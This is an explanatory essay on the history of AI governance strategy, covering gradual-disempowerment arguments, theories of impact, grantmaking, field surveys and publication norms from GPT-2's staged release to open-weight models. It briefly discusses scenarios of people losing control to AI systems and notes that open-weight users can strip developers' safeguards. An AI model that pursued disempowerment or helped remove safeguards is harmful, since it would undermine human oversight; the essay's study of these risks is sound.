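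Kosoy summarised the dispute in terms of what would settle it. Alignment research should come first if it is the harder problem, if companies will not solve it on their own, or if nobody can make progress on aligning AI with society until they can align it with one user. Work on the social problem should come first if companies will solve the single/single case (one AI, one user) in time. It also matters how bad life would be for everyone else if only a small group had aligned AI. Shah put the risk of existentially bad alignment failures at about 10 percent without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future, so he agreed with Critch that commercial incentives were strong. He still favoured alignment research because he was much more optimistic than Critch about ordinary governance.

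### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, including Krueger, made the argument again in their paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their scenario involves neither a production web nor a sudden loss of control. They asked why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do, and answered that it is partly because these systems cannot run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them.

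If AI can do these things more cheaply, each institution has a reason to rely on people less, and people lose the influence that came from being needed. Losing influence in one area can then make it harder to keep it in another. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, and the companies can use their wealth to shape the law and public opinion. People might end up unable to protect their basic interests even if no AI system ever seized power.

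This partly answers Christiano's question about the shareholders. Most people own little capital, so an AI faithful to shareholders could leave the majority with nothing to bargain with. Owners could lose their property too if the state stopped protecting it. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about oil states, whose governments can ignore their citizens because they do not need to tax them.

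The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from people no longer being needed to people no longer having power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in most democracies they keep their savings and vote in large numbers. But they live among workers who hope to retire one day, and a fully automated economy would have no such workers. Shulman's reply still has some force. People with honest AI advisers could see the change coming, and would have years to act while they still had votes, money and the ability to strike. Kulveit and colleagues feared that competition would make each step hard to refuse, even for people who saw where it led. That is a coordination problem, which better-aligned advisers might help with but would not solve by themselves.

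## How strategists decided which work would matter

Critch's scores for ten kinds of research depended on guesses about who would use the results. Governance researchers had to make similar guesses about a longer and vaguer list of projects. They could study patent law, arms races, Chinese industrial policy or the market for chips, and it was hard to say which would matter in twenty years.

Many strategists chose by writing down a theory of impact, a causal account of how a piece of work should lead to a better outcome. They started with a catastrophe to avoid or a good outcome to reach, worked back to the decisions that would cause it, and then asked what the project would add to those decisions. Charities that distribute mosquito nets reason in much the same way, but they can later count malaria cases, while people trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened have nothing similar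 to count.

### Untangling the questions

Carrick Flynn, who handled recruitment at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) for effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good. He argued that most people who wanted to help, however talented, could not yet contribute directly. He thought the field's questions were so entangled and poorly defined that most researchers had no way to start on them.

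Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, gave the example of asking how advanced AI might plausibly arrive and how the policy implications of each scenario differ. Progress might be piecemeal, as in the Industrial Revolution, or there might be a sudden jump. Without a good list of scenarios, nobody could say that a policy would help in some and be useless in others. Flynn called separating such questions "disentanglement research". He thought the aptitude for it was rare and hard to spot in advance, and counted himself among the people who had tried it and failed.

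Until someone made progress on this, Flynn thought, work on actual policies was mostly stalled. He did not know whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or hold developers strictly liable for accidents, and laws are hard to reverse once people have lobbied for them. He had even heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that openness might be harmful and that greater corporate concentration might help. He trusted only three recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, which was to fund joint research projects in neutral countries. Brundage pointed out that even if governments agreed to avoid arms races, they would still have to decide how. They could fund joint projects or, for instance, subsidise existing developers that accepted inspections, and nobody knew which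 approach was better.

Flynn advised everyone else to build up skills, get into influential positions and be ready to move quickly once the direction was clear. One reader objected that waiting can also do harm. If early choices are hard to reverse, leaving them to people who care less about the outcome may be worse than making a few mistakes. Advisers who speak up early also tend to have more influence later. China had already published a national AI plan. The objection is strong because it uses Flynn's own premise about irreversible choices to reach the opposite conclusion.

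The essay is now labelled "No longer endorsed", but its advice lasted for years. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career guide that circulated in 2021, still called for disentanglement research and advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning instead of pushing for a specific proposal.

### Three pictures of advanced AI

In a September 2020 essay, "AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact", Dafoe described three perspectives on what advanced AI might be like, each of which makes different work look important.

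In the *superintelligence perspective*, one or a few AI agents become vastly more capable than everybody else. The priority is then to find the groups most likely to build such a system and help them do it well, which is close to the default strategy of 2016. Dafoe added the problem of how a developer that succeeds should share control of the system and the wealth it produces. He called this problem constitution design.

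The *ecology perspective* replaces the single agent with many kinds of AI systems, some of which resemble services or corporations. Robin Hanson had imagined machine agents displacing people economically without any one moment of takeover. The engineer Eric Drexler expected many narrow services, each superhuman at its own task, and thought they would be easier to make safe.

Most economists and policy analysts roughly share the *general purpose technology perspective*, in which AI is comparable to steam power or electricity. Even fairly mundane systems could lower workers' share of income, make repression easier or weaken nuclear deterrence.

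Someone convinced by the second or third perspective may still think the total risk is high, but will expect it to be spread over many more scenarios. Dafoe also borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that raises existential risk indirectly. Addressing a risk factor can matter more than addressing the harm directly, as when a campaign against smoking prevents more cancer deaths than better chemotherapy. Social media may be a risk factor too, because if it has made democracies worse at deliberating, it may also have made them worse at governing AI.

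Almost anything that makes governments less competent is a risk factor in this sense, and choosing between subjects is much harder when each matters a little than when most don't matter at all. Dafoe, who saw this problem, wanted the field to be a "Metropolis" with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, instead of an isolated "Island", but he did not want it to fund every problem in social science.

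### What research leaves behind

In Dafoe's "asset-decision model" of research impact, research produces assets that may later help somebody with power, perhaps a chief executive, a general or an AI researcher, make an important decision well. Some assets are technical solutions or insights about strategy. Others are less tangible, such as a shared sense of the danger or an adviser whom the decision-maker already trusts.

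Dafoe used the term "product model" for the view that research is valuable mainly for its written answers. This view suits well-defined problems such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine, where the purpose of funding the research is to get the vaccine. In the field-building model, most of the value comes from how the work benefits researchers and those around them. Researchers become more competent, gain prestige, meet people in other fields, and train junior colleagues who go on to useful jobs.

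Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research lay outside the written product. For technical safety research, he thought the product accounted for a larger share of the value, but still less than half. He showed no calculation for either figure. He warned that researchers have an incentive to exaggerate the importance of their products, because grants and careers depend on them. Dafoe himself led a group that recruited and trained researchers, which gave him an incentive to understate the importance of those products.

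He still thought the best way to build the field might be to insist on good products, much as governments award science grants to the best proposals even though they justify the spending partly by the experts and companies it produces. He also expected written answers to matter more as a problem became urgent, up to the point where somebody has to draft a new institution's constitution.

### The failure to control the atom

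Dafoe's main example was the international control of AI, which he considered one of the field's most important problems. He predicted that any plan written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, but that writing one would leave people better prepared to write the real one.

Dafoe drew his evidence from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, and his writing helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that a dangerous arms race would follow without global control. When governments discussed such control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details that Wells could not have known, including bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the rules of the new United Nations and the characters of a few officials. The most serious plan, the American Acheson–Lilienthal Report, owed much to technical experts such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who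 had run the wartime bomb project, almost scuttled it. In Dafoe's judgement, Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a revised version to the United Nations, distorted the plan and argued for it poorly. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Dafoe concluded that the field should have experts on a wide range of subjects who can adapt what they know to the situation and whom powerful people trust. The failure of the Baruch Plan is better evidence against drawing up detailed plans early than for this remedy. The United States had brilliant experts with access to its leaders in 1946, and the plan still failed. A better advocate than Baruch might have saved it, but if Stalin was going to build a bomb whatever the Americans offered, more expertise would have made no difference.

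Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) opens with a successful effort to reduce nuclear risk. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote it, had left MIRI and now led the grantmaker's work on AI governance. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Two American foundations paid for a task force on preventing the weapons' spread, and Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it. The president of one foundation arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. After the meeting, Carter stayed to help the senators' staff draft a law. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

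Nearly every step from grant to outcome is on record, but it is still hard to say how much the grant achieved. Nunn later said the report had an astounding effect. However, Carter and William Perry wrote in a book that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. Without the report there might have been no law, or much the same law a few months later. The case also does not clearly favour either of Dafoe's models, since the senators needed both the report and Carter.

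### Goals that might do harm

Muehlhauser was looking for "intermediate goals" for AI, more specific than "reduce the risk of catastrophe" but broader than a single project. Nunn and Lugar could be confident that securing loose warheads would make the world safer, but he had trouble finding comparable goals for AI. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the danger, or it might shift development to countries with lower safety standards.

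He called this problem "sign uncertainty", because nobody knows whether the effect is positive or negative, and he illustrated it with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of doing nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. The second has the same chance of producing the benefit, a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40 percent chance of doing nothing. It is worth

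0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units.

The second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit of benefit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. A funder that expects most of its grants to fail can tolerate many that achieve nothing, but far fewer that backfire. Muehlhauser encountered this problem more often in governance grants than in technical alignment grants.

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and found very little agreement on which were worth reaching. (Longtermists give great weight to effects on the far future.) The veterans disagreed on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower existential risk. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, partly because the field had more veterans.

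He named two other obstacles. Only a few thousand people shared his concern for the long term, and few of them had the right skills. It was also hard to define a useful research project for anyone without that concern. The research he had found especially informative included forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive and studies of the chip supply chain, which would become the field's preferred means of influencing AI development.

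Muehlhauser advised building credibility for an "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years when people would make the most important decisions. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Flynn had given nearly the same advice four years earlier. Flynn had expected research to remove obstacles to policy, but Muehlhauser, who had tried such research himself, was not sure it had clarified much.

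### Mapping and polling the field

In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, published in January 2022, Sam Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. He arranged their work as a sequence. Strategy research identifies high-level goals, and tactics research finds plans for reaching them. Policy developers turn a plan into a precise request, advocates take it to the right official, and civil servants or companies carry it out. Field-building supports all of this by bringing people in and making them more effective.

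Clarke gave direct and indirect "stories for impact" for each kind of work. The direct story for studying how suddenly AI might improve is that if progress comes in a jump, only a few developers will matter, so governance should concentrate on influencing them. The indirect story is that a clearer account of the problem attracts more people to work on it. Clarke noted that ideas also move in the other direction, for example when an advocate learns that an official has no power to grant a request. One commenter doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone through the whole sequence.

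Later that year Max Räuker and Michael Aird tried to find out what people in the field believed. For Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, they wrote to 229 people they thought knowledgeable, and 107 replied. They asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals and which other goals they would add. They also asked for each person's "theory of victory", meaning the main plan for how humanity could plausibly get through the development of very powerful AI, and for estimates of the risk and of when such AI would arrive.

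A survey like this can identify disagreements and draw attention to neglected options, but it cannot show that a goal would help, because the respondents had no more experience of achieving these goals than anyone else and many had read the same essays. Räuker and Aird at first shared the results only with people who requested access. In July 2023 they made the results available to anyone with the link, still subject to a policy on sharing them further.

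*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* collected its answers in October and November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. One co-author later commented under the survey that ChatGPT and subsequent events had greatly changed the work to be done and opened several policy windows, so the list of goals already had some odd omissions. Flynn's preparations turned out to be useful, but a product launch created the opening, not a breakthrough in strategy research.

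In February 2026, organisers of a conference on existential risk asked a similar question. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of 59 people who agreed to publication. Each could choose, from 14 areas, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy led the list, and technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 percent. Respondents could leave technical research out and still think it important, since it already had far more people than some of the other areas. Critics complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos for them to read beforehand. One said that a related question, about which risks should get more or fewer resources, was ambiguous, because some respondents may have wanted more for every risk while others assumed a fixed budget.

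### One project, step by step

Clarke's examples of tactics research include a project on competition law, which could stop rival AI companies from agreeing on safety measures. An analysis of its theory of impact might go like this:

1. **Outcome.** A company releases a dangerous system too early because it expects a rival to do so first.
2. **Decisions.** Executives at both companies have to decide whether to agree on a minimum period of testing. Before that, their lawyers have to decide whether the executives may discuss it at all.
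3. **Missing asset.** The lawyers might allow the discussion if they had a careful analysis of which agreements are legal, or a promise from the competition authority not to prosecute.
4. **Contribution.** Large companies can already pay for excellent lawyers. An outside researcher adds something by starting earlier, being independent or proposing a change in the law.
5. **Possible harm.** Companies could use an exemption meant for safety to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

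Four things have to go right for the project to work. To illustrate with invented figures, there might be a 30 percent chance that the law is the real obstacle, a 50 percent chance that the researcher finds an answer lawyers accept, a 40 percent chance that the answer arrives in time, and a 25 percent chance that the companies then make an agreement and keep it. If each figure assumes the earlier steps succeeded, the project's chance of working is their product, 1.5 percent.

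Suppose the agreement would lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. The project would then lower it by 0.015 percentage points on average, which amounts to 1.2 million lives in a population of 8 billion, before subtracting any harm the project might do. With stakes this high, nearly any project that has some chance of working looks worth funding.

The most useful result of the exercise is a question the researcher can answer in a week, which is whether competition law is what prevents companies from cooperating. If the companies' lawyers say it isn't, the first step in the chain fails and the researcher can work on something else.

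### Where the method breaks

Small errors compound when estimates are multiplied together. If each of the four figures could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the project's chance of success could be anywhere from 0.3 percent to 7.6 percent, which could put it near the top or the bottom of most lists. The estimate also leaves out any benefit nobody thought of. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024) adds that neither experts nor professional forecasters have predicted AI developments reliably. It recommends testing strategies against several possible futures, which at least shows whether a project depends on one of them.

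Some theories of impact are also hard to prove wrong. If a project is supposed to help during an AI crunch time, its supporters can say until then that it has not come. Even afterwards, a good outcome will have many possible causes, as the Nunn–Lugar law did. Researchers can reduce this problem by naming early signs of success in advance. In the competition law case, a reasonable sign would be that a company's lawyers or a regulator asked for advice within two years.

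Field-building makes failure even harder to recognise, because a report that changes no decision may still have trained its writer. Clarke accepted that tactics research can be worth doing before anyone has shown that its goal is a priority, because the researcher learns something and the academic field grows. Taken literally, Dafoe's 80 percent means that an average project would keep four-fifths of its value even if its product were worthless. Dafoe would probably reply that worthless products bring neither credibility nor competence, which does limit the argument. But competent research on almost any subject trains people and earns them some credibility. Field-building is therefore a good reason to fund research in a young field, but not to prefer one topic over another unless that topic teaches something later decisions will require. A funder can ask whether the same person would learn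 as much from a project whose product is also likely to be useful.

Technical researchers have the same habit. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability, published a long list of theories of impact for the field, from catching deceptive systems to helping rival developers trust each other's AI. Such a list can mean that the research is valuable in many possible futures, or that no single reason for doing it is convincing enough. A handful of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that people in AI safety typically spend too much time on theories of impact. They have a point about mature research, where people often find unplanned uses for a good result. Their point is weaker for governance, where a proposal may be useless if it reaches the wrong official or reaches the right one a year late.

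## Publication norms, from openness to staged release

The people who write a paper or train a model decide whether to release it, so they can change how they publish without a law, a treaty or anyone else's permission. Publication was therefore the first point of influence over AI development that people worried about catastrophic risk tried to use. Withholding models also suited a field that was unsure which policies would backfire, because a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied.

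### OpenAI's promise and Bostrom's doubts

OpenAI, the most prominent new laboratory, began with the opposite policy. When it introduced itself as a non-profit, it promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). It wanted to spread AI as broadly and evenly as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that line the next day as ending "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

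Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that if everyone has AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people in AI safety disagreed about openness, and she considered the fear of concentrated power justified.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom reached different conclusions about the near and distant future. In the near term, he favoured nearly any increase in openness. Software and ideas can be copied for almost nothing, so publishing them lets more people use them, and he expected faster progress to do more good than harm, for example by reducing the 1.2 million road deaths each year. Requiring every company to publish might weaken the incentive to invest, but a laboratory that chose to publish its basic research would probably speed up progress.

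Bostrom's main long-term worry about openness was that it would make the AI race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be near the front. The leader may then lose first place if it pauses for six months to finish a safety mechanism, or accepts one that makes its system much slower. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

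Bostrom also saw long-term benefits in openness, which makes it harder for one group to keep AI's gains for itself and lets outsiders work on safety. Outsiders may be especially useful there, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. But safety researchers already published much of their work, so more openness might mainly speed up other AI research. He concluded that developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals, and that the long-term danger came mostly from sharing source code and scientific insights.

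A project could try to get both sets of benefits by starting open and closing later. Bostrom thought this might work, since anything published long before advanced AI arrives will have spread by then anyway. But a project that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share anything, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness. OpenAI took roughly this path, and its early openness did not commit it to sharing its later models.

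### Two steps toward secrecy in 2018

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which gave a more immediate reason for caution. They expected AI to make attacks cheaper by doing work that had required skilled people, such as writing a fraudulent email tailored to one victim. They wanted researchers to take possible misuse into account when choosing what to work on, and to warn the people it might affect. They also suggested exploring risk assessments before publication and arrangements in which a central provider controls access to a system, but they did not ask anyone to stop publishing.

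Misuse and racing call for different kinds of secrecy. A laboratory worried about a race should keep its best ideas secret, because rivals can build the rest themselves. If it is worried about criminals, it can often publish the idea and withhold the finished tool.

MIRI, which had concentrated on alignment theory, went much further that November. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that it would share less of its research by default. Under the new rule, quoted in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), most results would stay inside the institute unless it expected a specific safety benefit from releasing them. MIRI worried that a better understanding of how intelligent systems work could also help people build more capable ones. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the decision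 would at least show others what happens when an organisation keeps most of its results private.

At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that its unpublished research had made disappointing progress and that it was winding much of the work down. Outsiders learned less from this than Clark might have hoped, because they could not tell whether secrecy had protected anything dangerous or whether criticism would have exposed the problems sooner.

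### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI publicly tried a milder policy with GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, although this usually took a few tries, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would release only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the data because people could use such a system to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. It had predicted in its Charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, but it called this decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that some other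 researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do.

In May OpenAI described its approach as staged release, which means publishing successively larger or more capable versions of a model over time while watching for misuse. Parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, are a rough measure of its size:

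| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models, and a report on the release so far |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

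Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, reported that 72 percent of one group of readers had judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist might, so the result is better evidence of what a person can produce with GPT-2 than of what GPT-2 can produce alone.

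OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gave the reasons for publishing the full model in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the average was 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. The small gain over the previous version made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. This reasoning is reasonable for one decision but risky as a general rule, because a developer that compares each version only with the one before can end up approving almost anything in small enough steps.

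OpenAI's detection program recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company did not consider good enough to use alone. For example, if 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the program wrongly flagged 5 percent of the genuine ones (an invented figure), it would catch 95 machine-written articles but also flag 495 written by people. In August OpenAI had estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. At 99.9 percent on both kinds of article, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

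OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism, but OpenAI had found only some discussion of using it for spam and phishing. The delay may have worked, GPT-2 may not have been very useful to criminals, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Others had also published larger models since August, so by November OpenAI was finishing the staged release largely to give the field a complete example of one.

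### The people who copied it

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. The company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, a similar system for writing fake news, also adopted staged releases, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a small version of its model.

In June, a student named Connor Leahy nearly ended the experiment. He had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using computing power that Google provided free to researchers, and he planned to publish it on July 1. First he wrote about 11,000 words defending the decision and invited people to change his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post with the same title as Leahy's eventual answer, recounts that he talked to Clark and two of GPT-2's developers for an hour and still was not convinced. He then talked to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI and decided not to publish.

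Leahy was persuaded by the argument that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers would then need to be used to waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern. If they punished each other for delays, competition would gradually weaken their precautions. This argument applies the collective action argument about AI companies to individual researchers. Leahy's worry about GPT-2 itself had not grown much.

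Leahy's model was also much worse than he had thought. In *Addendum*, he admitted several mistakes in evaluating it and doubted that it could write even as well as the smallest GPT-2. On one standard text-prediction test, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. Withholding such a weak model was a fairly easy test of a norm, and commenters on the forum post pointed out that it was mostly symbolic. One suspected that attention from well-known people had influenced him as much as their arguments. Leahy agreed that withholding the model was symbolic, although he had written in *Addendum* that even a poor copy might save someone else computing power.

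In August 2019, Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues released a model the same size as GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2*. It did about as well as GPT-2 on most of their tests. The students had never worked on language models. They reused much of Grover's code and estimated that the computing power would have cost about $50,000 at commercial rates. They argued that keeping the model secret was pointless because so many people could replicate it, and that defenders needed it to recognise machine-written text.

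### Hype or rehearsal?

Many researchers had been hostile from the start. The most prominent complaint in the news and on Twitter was that OpenAI had called its model dangerous to get publicity. Others worried that researchers could not check or build on a model they did not have, and that a norm of withholding could leave the best systems to a few rich companies. The essay *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model because its author thought that side had received little thoughtful discussion, but it did not claim to settle the question.

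Supporters cared more about the precedent than about this model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that progress in AI research would be sustainable only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. On this view, it is sensible to practise on a model that is probably safe before a dangerous one exists. But repeated false alarms also teach people to ignore warnings, so the practice works only if the lab makes clear that it is practice. OpenAI used the word "experiment", but it also described the danger in terms that made headlines.

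Clark returned to the subject in 2024. According to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he still thought that risks forecast from a good understanding of the technology would arrive at some point, but admitted that people like him had a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. By then, training a model like GPT-2 cost around $20. Clark had also become more wary of asking governments for large powers based on one confident forecast. In a passage Willison quotes, he preferred to advocate a few ideas that would be good in any future.

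The critics were probably right about GPT-2 itself. The delay had little visible effect on misuse, and the Brown students ended OpenAI's control over models of that size about six months after the announcement. The delay was more useful as practice for later releases, because it got laboratories to discuss unreleased models with each other and produced methods that companies still use, such as deliberately adapting a model for harmful uses before release.

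### When publishing helps attackers more

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before publishing. OpenAI called its decision "responsible disclosure," a term from that field. Its critics replied with the field's arguments that attackers will find a flaw anyway and that secrecy is poor protection. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether those lessons apply to AI.

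They first considered how much publication helps each side. It helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge but could not have found it themselves. Those who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Who falls in that zone depends on what a researcher publishes. A new idea is most useful to experts, code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps those who cannot pay for the training. For defenders, the benefit also depends on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread.

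Disclosure works well for software flaws. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the problem, and computers install it automatically. Disclosure works less well for locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Disclosure works even less well for nuclear weapons, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

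Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the weaknesses AI exploits were often harder to fix than software flaws, and so more like flaws in physical locks, because they could lie in ordinary habits. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. A detector might help, but it would have to listen to private calls, and attackers could train their systems to evade it. Large technology companies, which have to defend their platforms, employ many AI researchers and could often make a discovery themselves without reading about it. Publishing it would then add more to the attackers' knowledge than to the defenders'.

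They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases. Their analysis did not cover accidents, military instability or the general benefits of open science, so a paper could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

Most contentiously, they rejected the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This question is useful for choosing a norm, since no norm can survive if everybody uses the excuse, but it is a poor way to predict what one decision will achieve. OpenAI's delay might therefore have been right as a norm for the field, even though it could not keep such models out of circulation for long.

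### Review before publication

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and campaign groups, began working with OpenAI on publication norms in 2019. In May 2021 it published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It asked researchers to discuss in their papers how the work could cause harm, and to disclose more about their methods, such as how much computing power they used. It asked laboratory heads to review possible harms early in a project and to praise researchers who point them out. It also asked conferences and journals to consider harms in peer review and to create a separate process for papers that raise serious concerns.

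Reviewing harms early is the most useful of these ideas, because a team that has spent a year on a model will not want to be told to keep it secret. The recommendations for conferences had a weakness. AI researchers usually post their papers online before a conference accepts them, so a reviewer who finds a danger may be months too late. A company that announces a model on its own website can avoid peer review altogether.

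*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access to a model. Normally the developer chooses the testers, who might worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. A board would remove some of that pressure if the developer accepted its choices.

### Access through an interface

By then OpenAI had found a more durable way to keep control. It ran GPT-3 on its own computers and, from June 2020, let approved customers send text to the model and receive its answers through an application programming interface (API). Toby Shevlane later called this kind of arrangement "structured access", in which the developer decides who can use a system and what they can do with it, without giving them a copy.

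Offering a model through an API avoids the main problem with staged release, which is that the developer cannot undo a stage. The developer can close the account of a customer it finds using the API for fraud, and if it discovers a dangerous behaviour, it can block that behaviour for everyone. But outside researchers can study only what the developer lets them see. They may be unable to look inside the model, or to repeat an experiment after the developer changes the model.

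The quick spread of interface access is weak evidence that companies will make sacrifices for safety. OpenAI gave commercial reasons as well as safety reasons for the API, which let it charge for GPT-3 without giving competitors the model. Like training from human feedback, interface access is a safety measure that companies adopt readily because it also helps their business. GPT-2's staged release was a greater sacrifice, since OpenAI gave up scientific credit and goodwill and had no product to sell.

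### Why one holdout is enough

If five developers can build a model and four keep it secret, the public still gets it if the fifth releases it. Publication therefore differs from most collective action problems, in which partial cooperation usually achieves something. If one factory breaks an agreement to pollute less, for example, the other factories' cuts still reduce pollution.

A group that publishes when others hold back may be careful and well-meaning. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that releasing a model would be harmful, and that each of five well-meaning groups, judging independently, has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If the groups voted and followed the majority, the chance of a harmful release would be about 6 percent. Leahy did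 roughly what Bostrom and his colleagues recommended when he asked for objections before publishing and then deferred to a norm he only partly agreed with.

Voting works only if everyone takes part and nobody leaks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In 2022 its developer, Stability AI, first offered access to a version on its own servers and planned to later release the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Somebody leaked them after 12 days. The paper notes that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

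People who reject a publication norm can have good reasons. In 2020 Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build and publish models like GPT-3. Its members argued that safety researchers outside the big companies needed models they could inspect, and that the companies' secrecy would not keep the technology from anyone with enough money. Leahy had done the most to uphold the norm in 2019, but he was now helping to undo it for reasons Bostrom had listed among the benefits of openness.

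A publication norm can delay release even if some groups don't follow it. How useful the delay is depends on how far behind those groups are and what everyone else does with the time.

### Open and restricted models in 2025 and 2026

Companies have not settled on one norm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public systems on many mathematics and programming tests. That August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that they did not reach its threshold for high risk. This testing was a more thorough version of the Middlebury researchers' experiment with GPT-2. It also accounted for the main difference between open weights and an API, which is that users with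 the weights can remove any safeguards the developer built in.

By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the strongest public models. A company that withholds a dangerous capability can therefore expect to delay its spread by months, much as OpenAI did in 2019, though the capabilities are now far more serious.

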